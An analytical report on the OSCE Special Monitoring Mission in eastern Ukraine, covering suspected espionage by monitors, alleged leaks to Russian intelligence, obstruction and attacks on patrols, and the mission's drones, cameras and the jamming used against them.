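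A Russian monitor can leak what a patrol saw without anyone's help, but he can falsify a report only if everyone else on the patrol goes along or at least keeps quiet. Mixing nationalities therefore protects well against false reports but only weakly against leaks. Adding people to a patrol makes a false report even less likely, but it also raises the chance that someone will leak information.

The mission collected about 50 to 60 patrol reports on a normal day in 2019. If each had come from a random pair of monitors, five or six patrols a day would have included a Russian. About one patrol a week would have been all Russian, but the mission prevented this by mixing nationalities. A Ukrainian position visited by a new random pair each day would have had a 54 per cent chance of seeing a Russian within a week and a 96 per cent chance within 30 days.

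The mission did not assign monitors at random. Each belonged to a team, and the mission tried to send the same monitors back to the same area, so the same Russian might have visited one checkpoint every week while no Russian ever visited another. Keeping the Russians apart also slightly increased the number of patrols that included one. If all 766 monitors had gone out in pairs, with no two Russians together, 41 of the 383 pairs (10.7 per cent) would have included a Russian.

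Nationality is also only a rough guide to loyalty. Most of the Russians may have been honest, and Härtel and colleagues mention that states allied with Moscow lent monitors too. A rule about nationality would not have stopped a Russian and a sympathetic colleague from another country from patrolling together. If 82 monitors, twice the number of Russians, had been willing to slant a report for Moscow, both members of a random pair would have been willing 1.1 per cent of the time, which is four times the earlier figure but still low. The share of pairs with at least one such monitor would have doubled to about 20 per cent.

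### The files that reached Russian intelligence

The most serious public allegation of a leak came from the German broadcaster ARD. In July 2018 its programme *Fakt* reported that the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, had internal documents from the mission. According to RFE/RL's *OSCE's Ukraine Observer Mission 'Concerned' About Reported Russian Spy Leak*, the programme's journalists thought a spy, probably a member of staff, had supplied the documents.

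LB.ua's *Confidential information reportedly leaked to Russia from OSCE SMM* (2018) lists internal reports on the areas outside government control and communications by Hug. The files also included short dossiers on members of the mission, covering their telephone numbers, health, finances, drinking habits and the types of women they found attractive. The defence analyst Mykhailo Samus wrote for UNIAN that the files gave the locations of cameras in the war zone, and he mentioned a note about a heavy drinker who had once slept through his patrol.

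The camera locations were probably the least damaging part. The mission mounted its cameras on masts about six metres tall and had to ask both sides for security guarantees before installing them, so local commanders must have known where many of them were. The dossiers were more dangerous because they described weaknesses that an intelligence officer could exploit with money or blackmail.

The mission neither confirmed nor denied the leak. In the statement published by the OSCE, the mission said it would examine the allegations but could not comment on documents of unknown origin. It added that it had protected its data from the beginning and fended off various cyber-attacks. Iryna Korobko, a media officer for the mission, sounded more alarmed in AFP's *OSCE Ukraine mission says claim of Russian spying 'big blow'* (2018). Ukraine's foreign ministry asked what the mission would do to prevent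 a repeat, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine wants to know what OSCE is doing to prevent Russian espionage*.

Hug gave the fullest reply, in Hromadske's *OSCE’s Alexander Hug Responds to Alleged Spy Leak*. He said ARD had contacted the OSCE in June and briefly shown its staff some alleged documents on a laptop, which was not enough to verify them. He also said the mission did not collect the kind of personal and financial information ARD had described or look into its staff's private lives.

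Hug's denial does not necessarily contradict the programme. Even if the mission kept no such dossiers, somebody could have written them. A colleague would be well placed to know who drank and who had missed a patrol. A hacker could have obtained reports and messages, but would have found it harder to compile such notes. Forgery is also possible, since a forger might well have mixed real documents with invented gossip. On the public evidence, an insider seems the most likely source, but this has not been established.

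It is also unclear whether the insider was Russian. RFE/RL and DW both summarised the programme without giving the insider's nationality. But Niland wrote in his Atlantic Council article that Russian monitors had gathered the personal information and that some had links to Russian military intelligence. In the same weeks, Klimkin claimed that every Russian in the mission worked for an intelligence service. Both men may have been right about some of the Russians, but the two news summaries do not support attributing this leak to a Russian.

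The contents of the dossiers give some reason to think that Russian intelligence tried to recruit monitors from other countries. Notes on monitors' love lives would be more useful for recruiting a Dane or a Spaniard than a Russian, whom Moscow could already put pressure on through employers, family and pension. But neither RFE/RL nor DW describes an approach to any monitor, so the only evidence of recruitment attempts is what the files contained.

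Samus doubted that an investigation would ever establish a credible version of events. He thought the OSCE might quietly ask someone to leave, but the number of Russians would not fall significantly because Russia had a good deal of influence in the organisation. The mission had 41 Russians in December 2019, which suggests that he was right about the numbers.

### An interpreter accused of spying for Ukraine

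Russia had made its own accusation two years earlier, against a Ukrainian. On 18 July 2016 the FSB announced that it had detained Artem Shestakov, an interpreter for the mission in Luhansk region, on Russian territory. It said he had given Ukraine's security service, the SBU, details of troop and equipment movements, unit locations and commanders' telephone numbers. According to the FSB, he had confessed, and had also informed on Pavel Dryomov, a Cossack commander who it said was killed by the Ukrainian services the previous December. The FSB had then let him go home, saying he had not harmed Russia's security.

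Oleksandr Tkachuk, the SBU's chief of staff, told RFE/RL that the story was "complete nonsense" and that Shestakov's release indirectly confirmed his innocence. An OSCE spokeswoman said Shestakov had probably been on leave when the FSB detained him. The mission's first public statement, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission confirms one of its staff in Luhansk region temporary out*, did not name him and confirmed only that a local employee had been out of reach during a holiday and was now safe. UNIAN carried a further statement in which the mission said it had no evidence for the allegations and was reviewing the situation.

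The case against Shestakov is weak because it rests on a confession made in FSB custody and reported only by the FSB. His release is hard to interpret. It would be surprising for Russia to free a man who had helped kill one of its allies, but Russia claimed not to be a party to the war, so by its own account information about the armed formations in Luhansk was not a Russian secret. The FSB may also have wanted publicity more than a prisoner. Russia detained several other local employees on similar grounds after February 2022.

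If the accusation was true, Shestakov did what Klimkin had feared Russian monitors would do. In that case, the bar on Ukrainian monitors did nothing to prevent it, because an interpreter saw and heard the same things as the monitors on patrol.

### Protecting information in a mission that Russia belonged to

The mission had no security classification system. EU and NATO missions grade documents as secret or top secret and clear people to read them, and UN missions have grades up to "strictly confidential". According to Giardullo and colleagues, the OSCE mission's managers protected the most sensitive material by giving individual members access to particular electronic folders and briefing notes on a need-to-know basis.

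There was only one marking for documents that left the mission, "OSCE+", which limited their release to the OSCE's participating States, its own institutions and its partner countries in Asia and the Mediterranean. Russia was a participating State, so the marking did not keep these documents from Russia.

A spy in the mission was therefore useful mainly for passing on information that the states did not receive, or received too late. A monitor could report a Ukrainian gun's position by phone the day he saw it, and more precisely than the daily report did. He could also pass on the next day's plans. Tymchuk, of the Information Resistance project, said his group had recorded cases in which separatists knew where patrols were going and removed heavy weapons before the patrols arrived. If so, a leak could distort the mission's findings even when monitors accurately reported what they saw.

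Neither advance warning of that kind nor shelling after a visit proves a leak. Patrols travelled by day in recognisable vehicles and stopped at checkpoints, where any guard could telephone ahead. Testing Klimkin's statement that firing began 15 to 20 minutes after patrols with Russians arrived would require knowing how often it began after patrols without Russians. The mission recorded an average of about 1,100 ceasefire violations a day in 2017, so firing would have followed many visits by coincidence.

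Restricting access to folders could protect personnel files, senior officials' correspondence and patrol plans, and it narrows the list of suspects after a leak. It cannot stop monitors from passing on what they saw on patrol. Some information may also have leaked without any help from staff. Giardullo and colleagues mention a concern that the warring sides were secretly watching the video from the mission's drones. Stronger encryption would have helped against that, regardless of the monitors' nationalities.

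Tighter secrecy would have made the mission harder to spy on, but it would also have given staff fewer chances to catch a false report. Monitors check one another's work by comparing patrol notes, drone pictures and satellite images, and when fewer people can see all of these, fewer can notice an error or omission. Giardullo and colleagues found that, too often, monitors already had trouble getting satellite images quickly, partly because headquarters controlled the requests.

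### Whether excluding Russians would have stopped the leaks

Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that many, if not all, of the Russian monitors were suspected of spying. They also heard in interviews that people of other nationalities had passed information to the Kremlin or its allies in Donetsk and Luhansk. The evidence for this is thin, because they interviewed only nine people, all unnamed, and do not specify how many made the claim, which nationalities they meant or what information was passed. The claim is still worth taking seriously, because the interviewees had worked in the mission or helped to manage it, and because it fits the apparent purpose of the dossiers.

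Even without Russian monitors, a small number of informers would have been enough to leak the mission's work. If the mission had sent all 41 Russians home and, to take an arbitrary figure, ten of the remaining 725 monitors had been informing Moscow, a random pair would have included an informer only 2.7 per cent of the time. Before the Russians left, a random pair would have included one of them 10.4 per cent of the time. But over 30 daily visits by different pairs, the chance that at least one informer saw a given position would still have been 57 per cent. An informer in an office with access to the right folders would not have needed to go on patrol.

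Excluding Russians would probably have reduced the leaks without ending them. The size of the reduction depends on how many of the Russian monitors were informing, which nobody outside the intelligence services knows. Exclusion would also have removed the obvious suspects, and a mission that believed it had solved the problem might have become less careful with its files. Friedrich and Mackiewicz similarly call data security and need-to-know access extremely important even in a mission without Russians, since Russia could still influence monitors from other countries.

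### Choosing and dismissing monitors

The best-documented misconduct by a Russian monitor was his behavior on camera, not a false report or a proven leak. In October 2015 the Ukrainian television channel 1+1 filmed Maxim Udovichenko, a monitor in government-controlled Severodonetsk, apparently drunk. He said he had served in a special forces brigade of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and had retired in 2010 as a lieutenant colonel. He insulted Ukraine in front of a local resident and seemed to threaten a journalist. He also said that "the entire armada" had gone to Syria. Kyiv Post took this to mean Russian troops who had been fighting in Ukraine, though Moscow denied that any had fought there.

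The mission dismissed him, citing alcohol abuse and breaches of the code of conduct's requirements of professionalism and impartiality, according to KHPG, the human rights group in Kharkiv. His past in the GRU was not among the stated reasons. Many monitors of other nationalities were also former soldiers, and the mission needed people who could recognise weapons. He had left a GRU brigade five years earlier and was not necessarily still working for the GRU, but it would have been reasonable to ask whether he was.

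The mission had little opportunity to ask, because governments chose the candidates. Shiv Sharma, an OSCE press officer, told Kyiv Post that recruitment was rigorous but that the organisation had to rely on the good will of the states that proposed seconded staff. The code of conduct also relied on good will. Every monitor signed a pledge to follow it, and a serious breach meant immediate dismissal, which the mission said in 2016 had happened on rare occasions. The code gave managers grounds to act once they had proof, but it was unlikely to deter a trained intelligence officer, who would sign the pledge and avoid public misconduct.

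Without such proof, managers found it hard to remove anyone. Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that dismissing seconded staff was politically sensitive and that the mission had no clear, enforceable system for holding them to account. Managers often moved poor performers to another team or region instead. This problem applied to seconded staff in general, not only Russians, but a dispute with Moscow over one of its monitors could have been especially damaging because Russia could block the mission's next mandate.

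Monitors could also come under suspicion on very little evidence. In 2014 Tymchuk published a screenshot from the Russian embassy's website that listed Vladimir Likhachyov, one of the monitors, as an embassy employee. He said that Russian propaganda had used Likhachyov's comments against Ukrainian troops and that Likhachyov was suspected of spying. The screenshot, if genuine, was evidence of a connection with the Russian state, but any monitor whom a government had selected and lent to the mission had some connection of that kind. It did not show that Likhachyov had passed on any information.

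### Distrust on both sides

The mission lost trust whether or not the accusations were true. Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that the allegations against Russian monitors and Ukrainian staff together damaged its credibility. Other incidents fed the same suspicions. In 2014 observers spotted armed separatists in Donetsk using one of the mission's vehicles, and the mission expressed regret and promised to prevent a recurrence. The episode could look like collusion even without proof that a Russian monitor had lent them the car.

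The mission's internal safeguards could do little about this. A Ukrainian soldier who saw a Russian monitor at his checkpoint had no way to watch the evening discussion in which a patrol agreed on its report, or to check who had access to a folder. Publishing the number of Russians, as the spokesman did for Mariupol, at least corrected the most exaggerated claims. Publishing the result of an inquiry into the ARD files might have helped more, although confirming the leak would have made matters worse in the short term.

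Excluding the Russians would probably have won the mission some trust in Kyiv. It might also have hurt the mission's standing on the other side of the contact line, but that is less certain. Härtel and colleagues thought the Russians helped to make the mission acceptable to the separatists, but the separatists' leaders denounced it anyway. DFRLab's *Russian Disinformation War Turns Into Physical Harassment Against OSCE* quotes two of them. Alexander Zakharchenko, who led the armed formations in Donetsk, accused the monitors of overlooking Ukrainian violations. His counterpart in Luhansk, Igor Plotnitsky, held the OSCE responsible for the destruction of some 300 houses.

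## How monitors were kept out, threatened and attacked

Monitors of any nationality could report only on what they could reach. The mission's mandate provided for safe and secure access throughout Ukraine, but guards turned patrols back at checkpoints, both forces left mines on or beside the roads, and in 2014 armed groups held eight monitors for about a month. The mission documented much of this itself, since it had to report every restriction. Its series of studies on such impediments runs from the OSCE's *Restrictions to SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments*, which covers January to June 2016, to the edition on the first half of 2021.

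### Refusals, delays and conditions

The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021), which covers July to December 2020, distinguishes four kinds of restriction. A denial stops a patrol from reaching a place or crossing the contact line. Conditional access lets a patrol through only if it meets a condition, such as accepting an escort or showing the monitors' national passports. A delay is a wait that the mission considered unreasonably long. "Other impediments" covers interference with equipment, such as gunfire at a drone. The mission counted 193 restrictions in eastern Ukraine in those six months, including 134 denials, 20 delays and nine cases of conditional access.

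Guards who refused a patrol commonly cited orders from superiors, an exercise, an operation or demining, but they sometimes let civilians through. In January 2020, a guard north of Petrivske, a settlement south of Donetsk, turned a patrol away because of "ongoing special operations" while civilian cars crossed in both directions, according to Ukrinform's *Militants restrict SMM's freedom of movement in Donbas* (2020). Monitors also saw civilian traffic pass at Novoazovsk, near the Sea of Azov, where guards cited only their orders. Guards at nearby Zaichenko said they were concerned for the monitors' safety, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM reports on freedom of movement restrictions in Donbas*.

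Some conditions were minor, such as a quick look into a trailer. Others were harder to accept, because a guard who checked passports learned the monitors' nationalities, and one who searched bags might find notes from the other side of the line. Refusing such demands delayed patrols. Ukrinform's *Occupiers delay OSCE SMM members near Stanytsia Luhanska, trying to 'inspect luggage'* describes a patrol that refused two of them and waited 98 minutes before the guards let it through anyway.

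The mission also had to visit the sites where the two sides stored withdrawn weapons. It faced restrictions in two of 32 inspections in the second half of 2020, compared with 14 of 66 in the first half. At one site an armed man asked for a signed document allowing the inspection. At another the gate was locked and nobody was there to open it.

Even when patrols reached their destination, people sometimes declined to give them information about an incident. This happened nine times in the same six months, always in non-government-controlled areas. Five of these cases were at medical facilities, where staff said they needed permission from those in control before they could help confirm a civilian casualty.

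Ukrinform's *Kyiv demands Moscow stop intimidating OSCE observers* (2017) reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry said the obstruction was meant to conceal the Kremlin's responsibility for fuelling the conflict. The pattern of refusals gives this claim some support. The Minsk Memorandum of September 2014 bans heavy weapons from an area in the south of Donetsk region, with Novoazovsk at one corner, and calls for the OSCE to monitor the ban. Before the pandemic, about 60 per cent of all the mission's restrictions occurred in the non-government-controlled south of that region. In late 2020, about 61 per cent of patrols sent there were still restricted, and on 1 December guards at four different checkpoints refused the same patrol. But the refusals don't show what was behind the checkpoints, and an army at war has reason to hide permitted positions as well as banned ones.

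The mission spoke daily to the Ukrainian officers of the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination, and a patrol in trouble on the government side could ask them to intervene. After the Russian officers left the centre, the mission could no longer get their help when guards on the other side stopped a patrol.

### The contact line during the pandemic

From 21 March 2020 in Donetsk region, and from 23 March in Luhansk region, the armed formations repeatedly refused to let the mission cross the contact line. Patrols in Donetsk region got across on 144 of 313 attempts (46 per cent) in the first half of the year. In the second half they got across on 123 of 152 (81 per cent), but only by meeting conditions such as showing negative Covid tests, having guards disinfect the vehicles or announcing the crossing in advance. The number of crossings fell despite the higher success rate because the mission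 made about half as many attempts.

Public health partly explains this. The mission had sent many of its own staff home, and most of the armed formations' checkpoints in Donetsk region were closed to civilians too. Near Zolote, in Luhansk region, guards let the mission through when no other traffic could pass. But the OSCE reports that patrols in Luhansk region crossed on 183 of 184 attempts in the first half of the year and all 123 in the second, which suggests that the leaders in Donetsk had chosen a harder line. The Luhansk figures look slightly too high, since the same study lists ten refusals at the Stanytsia Luhanska bridge in early July. Luhansk was also not always the easier region. TASS carried a complaint by the OSCE Chair that within one week armed formations had blocked crossings at multiple places there and twice in Donetsk region.

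The formations also stopped nearly all the mission's travel between the areas they held in the two regions. The mission in effect split into three parts, one in government-controlled areas and one in each of the two territories outside government control, where staff and supplies ran short.

### The yearly figures and what they omit

Hug told a briefing in June 2016 that those in control outside government-held areas had restricted the mission six times as often as Ukrainian forces had that year, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. That ratio implies that they imposed about 86 per cent of the restrictions. Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021) gives the mission's own figure for 2020, which was higher, at 96 per cent.

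| Period | Restrictions | Average per day | Share in non-government-controlled areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2016 | – | – | about 86% |
| July–September 2019 | – | – | 92% |
| January–June 2020 | 655 | 3.6 | 96% |
| July–December 2020 | 193 | 1.0 | 93% |
| 25 January–7 February 2021 | 22 | 1.6 | 95% |
| Two weeks in September 2021 | 39 | 2.8 | – |

The early 2021 count comes from Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). The September count comes from Mikko Kinnunen, the OSCE's special representative in the Minsk talks, as reported in Mezha's *Over 250 ceasefire violations per day during September* (2021). For the first half of 2020, the table uses the figure in the OSCE's chart, which is four restrictions lower than the figure in its text.

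The mission warned readers not to take the fall in restrictions from 655 to 193 as a great improvement in access. It had cut its patrols in non-government-controlled parts of Donetsk region from 1,501 to 861 and sent fewer of them to places where they were usually refused entry. A checkpoint near Verkhnoshyrokivske accounted for 108 restrictions in the first half of the year. It was closed for the whole of the second half but added only three restrictions to the count, all in early July, because patrols then stopped going there.

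Dividing restrictions by patrols removes part of this distortion. In non-government-controlled areas, the mission recorded about 23 restrictions per 100 patrols in the first half of 2020 and about eight in the second. In government-controlled areas, the rate was about 0.5 per 100 patrols in both periods. The published patrol numbers for government-controlled Luhansk do not add up for the second half, but correcting them would only lower that rate. A patrol was at least fifteen times as likely to face a restriction outside government control.

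Ukrainian forces obstructed the mission too. Of the 11 restrictions recorded on their side in late 2020, six were denials, including some near Krasnohorivka and Berdianske, one was a delay, and four were other impediments. SCEEUS also notes occasional limits on access to installations on the Ukrainian side. Gunfire at the mission's drones was split much more evenly between the two sides than refusals were.

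The totals, and therefore the 93 per cent share, also leave out roads that the mission regularly avoided because of mines, for which the two sides were about equally at fault. In the second half of 2020, monitors in Donetsk region spotted more than 230 previously unseen anti-tank mines in government-controlled areas, all of which they took to be Ukrainian, and a similar number that they attributed to the armed formations.

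### Abductions, a death and a blockade

In the spring of 2014 gunmen sometimes held patrols for hours, and new checkpoints appeared every day. In late April armed men in Sloviansk detained a German-led team of military inspectors, who were not part of the mission, for a week. On 26 May an armed group seized a four-member patrol from the mission's Donetsk team, the first time OSCE staff had been abducted, and on 29 May another patrol disappeared in Luhansk region.

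The captors made no apparent demands. Mark Etherington, one of Apakan's two deputies, contacted armed groups from Donetsk while Hug worked through his contacts in Kyiv. The Swiss president raised the matter with Putin, and the OSCE's envoy Heidi Tagliavini appealed on television. The groups released the first patrol on 26 June and the second on 28 June. The OSCE's history of the mission is inconsistent about how long they were held, but by its dates the first patrol was captive for 31 days and the second for 30.

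One of the eight was Russian, but that did not prevent the abductions. The armed groups were fragmented and had little clear central command, so the men who stopped a car may not have cared what Moscow would think. The mission afterwards bought more armoured vehicles, hired security staff and made new monitors take a course that included an exercise in being held captive. When Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was shot down on 17 July, killing all 298 people on board, the wreckage fell in the area where gunmen had seized monitors weeks earlier. The mission used contacts from its negotiations to get itself and foreign experts to the site.

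On 23 April 2017 an explosion, most likely from an anti-tank mine, hit an armoured vehicle on a routine patrol near Pryshyb, in the non-government-controlled part of Luhansk region. It killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, and injured two monitors. The OSCE asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that investigates breaches of the laws of war, to send independent experts to examine the scene. They concluded that laying an anti-vehicle mine indiscriminately on a road used by civilians violated international humanitarian law. In its summary of their findings, the OSCE did not identify who was responsible.

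Apakan wrote to the signatories of the Minsk agreements to ask for accurate maps of the mined areas and a joint plan to clear them. He wrote again almost a year later. Nobody had answered either letter when the OSCE published its history.

On 15 and 16 October 2021, a crowd rallied outside the monitors' hotel in Donetsk and kept patrols from leaving. Panchenko traces the blockade to Ukraine's capture of an officer from the armed formations, so it punished the monitors for something they had no part in. Natalia Tolub, writing for the advocacy group Promote Ukraine, called the protesters Russian mercenaries. Residents had also protested there of their own accord in earlier years. Olga Scripovscaia, who took over the Donetsk team in 2015, recalls that they gathered because they expected the mission to stop the war. But the armed formations controlled the city in 2021 and could presumably have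 cleared the entrance at any time.

On 19 October, Daniela De Ridder, a German member of parliament and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's special representative on Eastern Europe, called for an end to the restrictions (*OSCE PA Special Representative on Eastern Europe decries restrictions placed on monitors*, 2021). For a week, the blockade disrupted monitoring more than any single checkpoint could, because patrols could not leave their hotel to look for another road.

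### Daylight and paved roads

After Stone's death the mission stopped posting new monitors to the east for five months and confined its patrols to concrete or asphalt roads, which many places near the contact line lacked. Some weapons sites became difficult to inspect, technicians could not drive to broken cameras to repair them, and drones that needed soft ground to land on flew less. Apakan allowed exceptions after studying each case, partly so that monitors could still visit elderly people in villages without a paved road.

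The older rule against patrolling after dark also shortened daytime visits, because monitors had to drive both ways in daylight. Suppose a December day has eight hours of light and the border is three hours' drive from the patrol's base. The monitors then have two hours to work there, and a 98-minute wait like the one near Stanytsia Luhanska would leave them 22 minutes. A forward patrol base close to the border would have solved the problem, but those in control of the area would not give the security assurances the mission needed to open one, which let them shorten every visit without turning any patrol back.

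Two people who had patrolled for the mission thought it had become too cautious. Steven Bowkett, a former British officer who served as a monitor from 2014 to 2018, told the Kyiv Post in early 2022 that its managers were timid and over-controlling. Vanda Dahlbom, a Swedish policewoman, said troops moved and broke the ceasefire once the monitors were back at base. Both called the security rules "draconian" and described most patrols as uneventful drives with stops to listen for distant explosions. Serving monitors told the newspaper that the mission sent out at most 20 patrols a day along the whole front, compared with about 28 a day in all of eastern Ukraine in late 2020, by the OSCE's count. The number was lower partly because several governments had just recalled their staff.

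Bowkett's criticism is fair insofar as managers chose the rules, but those managers answered to governments that disagreed about risk. According to the OSCE's history, some states publicly wanted monitors in dangerous places but were highly protective of their own citizens. The sides could have made the rules unnecessary by clearing mines and guaranteeing safety at night, but they did neither. As a result, a single explosion limited patrols for years, and places that patrols no longer tried to reach were not counted as refusals.

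### The border and the mission at two Russian checkpoints

The armed formations held the Ukrainian side of a 409 km stretch of the border with Russia. The Minsk Protocol had called for permanent OSCE monitoring of the border, because weapons and fighters could enter there. The mission made 160 visits to border areas outside government control in the second half of 2020, a third fewer than in the first half. It met restrictions on only four of 105 visits in Donetsk region, but in Luhansk region guards denied it access on 32 of 55, mostly near disused crossing points such as Izvaryne and Voznesenivka. The mission concluded that its work at the border was neither comprehensive nor independent.

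A separate OSCE mission watched from the Russian side of the border. Russia requested it in 2014, and all 57 OSCE states agreed. Its observers worked at two checkpoints, Gukovo and Donetsk (a Russian town, not the Ukrainian city). The OSCE says they kept watch around the clock and numbered 22 when the mission closed.

According to SCEEUS, the observers' area covered about 40 metres of the 409 km of border, or roughly one ten-thousandth, and they could not even move freely within the checkpoints. They counted what passed in front of them. One OSCE weekly update from 2020 records 13 people in military-style clothing crossing on foot, nine into Russia and four into Ukraine, and has a heading for families with a lot of luggage. Such counts gave some idea of ordinary traffic but could not cover convoys elsewhere, like the vehicles that the larger mission's drones filmed in 2018.

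SCEEUS calls the arrangement a fig leaf that let Moscow claim someone was monitoring the border, and argues that Russia used the observers' reports to support its denials of involvement. The observers' figures may have been accurate, but a reader could wrongly conclude from two quiet checkpoints that the whole border was quiet. In September 2021 Russia refused to extend even this mission, and it closed.

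### How uneven access skews a report

Obstruction can make an honest report misleading. Suppose each side commits 100 violations. Monitors see 60 per cent of them on the open side, where they move freely, but only 20 per cent on the closed side. Their report will then place 60 of the 80 recorded violations, or 75 per cent, on the open side.

More generally, if the open side commits A violations and the closed side B, and monitors see shares p and q of them, the open side's share of the report is

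pA / (pA + qB).

If monitors record 60% of violations on the open side and 20% on the closed side, the closed side would have to commit three times as many violations before the report showed the two as equal. If each side committed 100 violations, a commander who closed his territory could cut his recorded violations from 60 to 20 without changing what his forces did, and the other side's share of the recorded total would rise from half to three quarters. Obstruction therefore benefits the side that does it, unless the monitors also report the refusals.

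Imagine that the mission had planned 300 visits on each side and that guards on the closed side turned back 200 of them:

| | Open side | Closed side |
|---|---|---|
| Violations committed | 100 | 100 |
| Visits attempted | 300 | 300 |
| Visits refused | 0 | 200 |
| Visits completed | 300 | 100 |
| Violations seen | 60 | 20 |
| Violations seen per 100 completed visits | 20 | 20 |

The last row corrects the impression that the open side is worse, but only if the places monitors were kept out of resemble the places they reached. A commander would more likely close places with something to hide, so the true number of violations on the closed side is probably higher than the corrected figure. The correction also requires a record of the refusals. In 2020 the mission partly gave up on visits it had no hope of completing. If it skips 200 such visits, the record shows only the 20 violations that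 monitors saw, with no refusals to correct for.

The mission's findings on weapons do not follow this pattern. In July–September 2019, non-government-controlled areas accounted for 92 per cent of restrictions and 80 per cent of the weapons the mission found in breach of the withdrawal rules. Ukrinform reports that the mission found more than 1,800 such weapons in 2020, 87 per cent of them in those areas. If monitors had really seen 60 per cent of the forbidden weapons in government-controlled areas and 20 per cent of those in non-government-controlled areas, the armed formations would have needed twelve times as many as the Ukrainian forces to produce the 2019 figure.

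That is possible, but the mission's view of weapons was probably less uneven than its access by road. Drones and satellites found most of the weapons that quarter, and guards could stop a patrol's car without hiding weapons from them. If analysts searched the closed areas more intensively because patrols could not go there, the mission may even have seen a larger share of the weapons on that side, and the 80 per cent figure could exaggerate the difference.

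Obstruction probably distorted the record of civilian casualties more. Monitors needed to speak to doctors and relatives to confirm that shelling had wounded someone, and a drone could not do that. When staff at a medical facility in Horlivka declined to confirm a casualty without permission, they may have kept a victim of Ukrainian fire out of the mission's reports.

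## What drones, cameras and satellites could see

The mission flew its first drone in October 2014 and later added cameras on masts, satellite images and microphones. It wanted to see places that guards or mines kept its patrols from reaching, and to keep watching after dark, when patrols had stopped. According to ZIF, a German centre for international peace operations, it also wanted to keep its staff further from danger. The devices let the mission observe much more, but the two sides could refuse sites for cameras, jam drones and shoot at both, so it still needed some co-operation from the forces it was watching.

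### Drones for three distances

The mission's long-range drone was the Schiebel Camcopter S-100, an unmanned helicopter that could fly 160 km. It was the mission's only drone with infrared sensors, which detect heat and so show people and engines in the dark. A contractor supplied the pilots and camera operators. The mission planned the flights, and one of its monitors usually sat beside the camera operator to direct the search. In September 2020, one of these drones filmed people in the evening and at night inside two of the three areas from which both sides had agreed to withdraw, according to an OSCE daily report (2020).

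For shorter distances, specially trained monitors flew the mission's own drones. The mid-range drones, in use from November 2015, were mostly French Delair-Tech DT18s, with a range of 15 to 30 km. The small ones were off-the-shelf DJI Phantom and Inspire quadcopters, with a range of 3 to 5 km. By the end of 2019 the mission had more than 50 small and mid-range drones and had nearly reached its goal of one small drone for each patrol group.

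Small drones let patrols stop at the edge of a minefield and look a few kilometres further. Monitors used them to film trenches, mines and shell damage, and to compare a street before and after an attack. The monitors still had to drive to within 5 km of what they wanted to see, so a quadcopter was little help in a district that patrols could not enter. The smaller drones also flew lower than the Camcopter, which made them easier to hit and jam, and they had shorter flight times and needed better weather.

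The Minsk Memorandum banned drones from a security zone at least 30 km wide along the contact line but exempted the mission's own, as Popular Science's *The past and future of the drones that monitored ceasefires in Ukraine* explains. Under this rule, a soldier could in principle assume that a drone overhead was there to monitor him rather than to aim artillery, but he could not easily tell one shop-bought quadcopter from another, and he had a reason to shoot if he suspected the other side of breaking the ban. The mission also flew well beyond the zone, as far as the Russian border.

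On 17 October 2014 Germany, France, Italy and Russia offered the mission military drones, but it turned them down in favour of civilian aircraft under its own control. Giardullo and colleagues, who describe the offer, do not say who would have flown the military drones. If the donors had supplied the crews, Russia would have been filming a war in which its own forces were fighting.

### Jamming, gunfire and a gap of 18 months

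The first drone flight took place on 23 October 2014, seven months after the OSCE created the mission. By August 2016, people on the ground were shooting at the drones or jamming them almost twice a week. Jamming is easy because a drone works out its position from satellite signals that are very weak by the time they reach it. A transmitter on the ground can drown them out, and the drone may then drift, turn back or crash. In February 2017, Russian-speaking men took one of the small drones from its operators at gunpoint.

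The long-range drones were the most expensive to lose. The first ones could not fly in fog or freezing temperatures, and after combatants had shot down several, the Austrian supplier ended the contract because of the risk. Negotiations over a new contract were slow, and the mission flew no long-range drones for more than 18 months. The mine explosion that killed Joseph Stone in April 2017 happened during this period. For the next eleven months, patrols were largely confined to paved roads, and the mission had no infrared drone to send where patrols could not go.

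The mission resumed long-range drone flights on 28 March 2018. In June somebody fired surface-to-air missiles at one of the drones near Betmanove, and the mission published the video. It lost three more long-range drones to gunfire or jamming between 27 October 2018 and 18 April 2019. Giardullo and colleagues cite an RFE/RL report that the first of these three went down after filming a Russian missile system.

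The long-range drones took almost 17 per cent of the mission's budget in 2016, but the contractor bore the cost of any aircraft it lost. This protected the budget from losses until the contractor decided the work was not worth the risk. Later the OSCE agreed to share the risk with the supplier, and some states helped pay through voluntary contributions. In 2018 the OSCE awarded drone contracts worth 26.3 million euros over two years, or about an eighth of the mission's spending in each year.

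The mission's drones continued to face signal interference and gunfire. UATV, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reported that the mission logged 2,386 instances of signal interference in 2021, or six or seven a day. This is far above the 2016 rate, but the two figures are not comparable because the mission had many more drones by 2021 and the later count may include several instances on one flight. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records 21 multiple launch rocket systems in unoccupied Luhansk region* describes a long-range drone that met interference on both its GPS signals near Oleksandrivka on 19 February 2021. In a daily report from that autumn, the OSCE (2021) notes small-arms fire at small drones near three places outside government control, and another drone that its operators could no longer steer. On 23 February 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion, another of the mission's drones lost its GPS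 signal.

It was often hard to establish who had shot at or jammed a drone. A rifle shot comes from nearby, but a jammer can work from many kilometres away, possibly from across the contact line. Friedrich and Mackiewicz say that the Russian-backed forces in particular targeted the mission's devices. Researchers at DFRLab identified modern Russian jamming equipment in the area, which fits that judgement. But Ukrainian forces also had reasons to keep drones away from their positions, and both sides fired at the mission's drones.

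### Cameras and microphones

The mission installed its first camera in January 2016 at Shyrokyne, a village on the Sea of Azov, and another near Donetsk airport a few months later. It had 20 camera systems by May 2019 and 24 by the end of that year. They covered crossing points, the areas both sides had agreed to withdraw from, and a few places where fighting was frequent. Some recorded daylight images, and others were thermal cameras, including a set that Germany donated. Most stood on fixed masts, but a few were on trailers.

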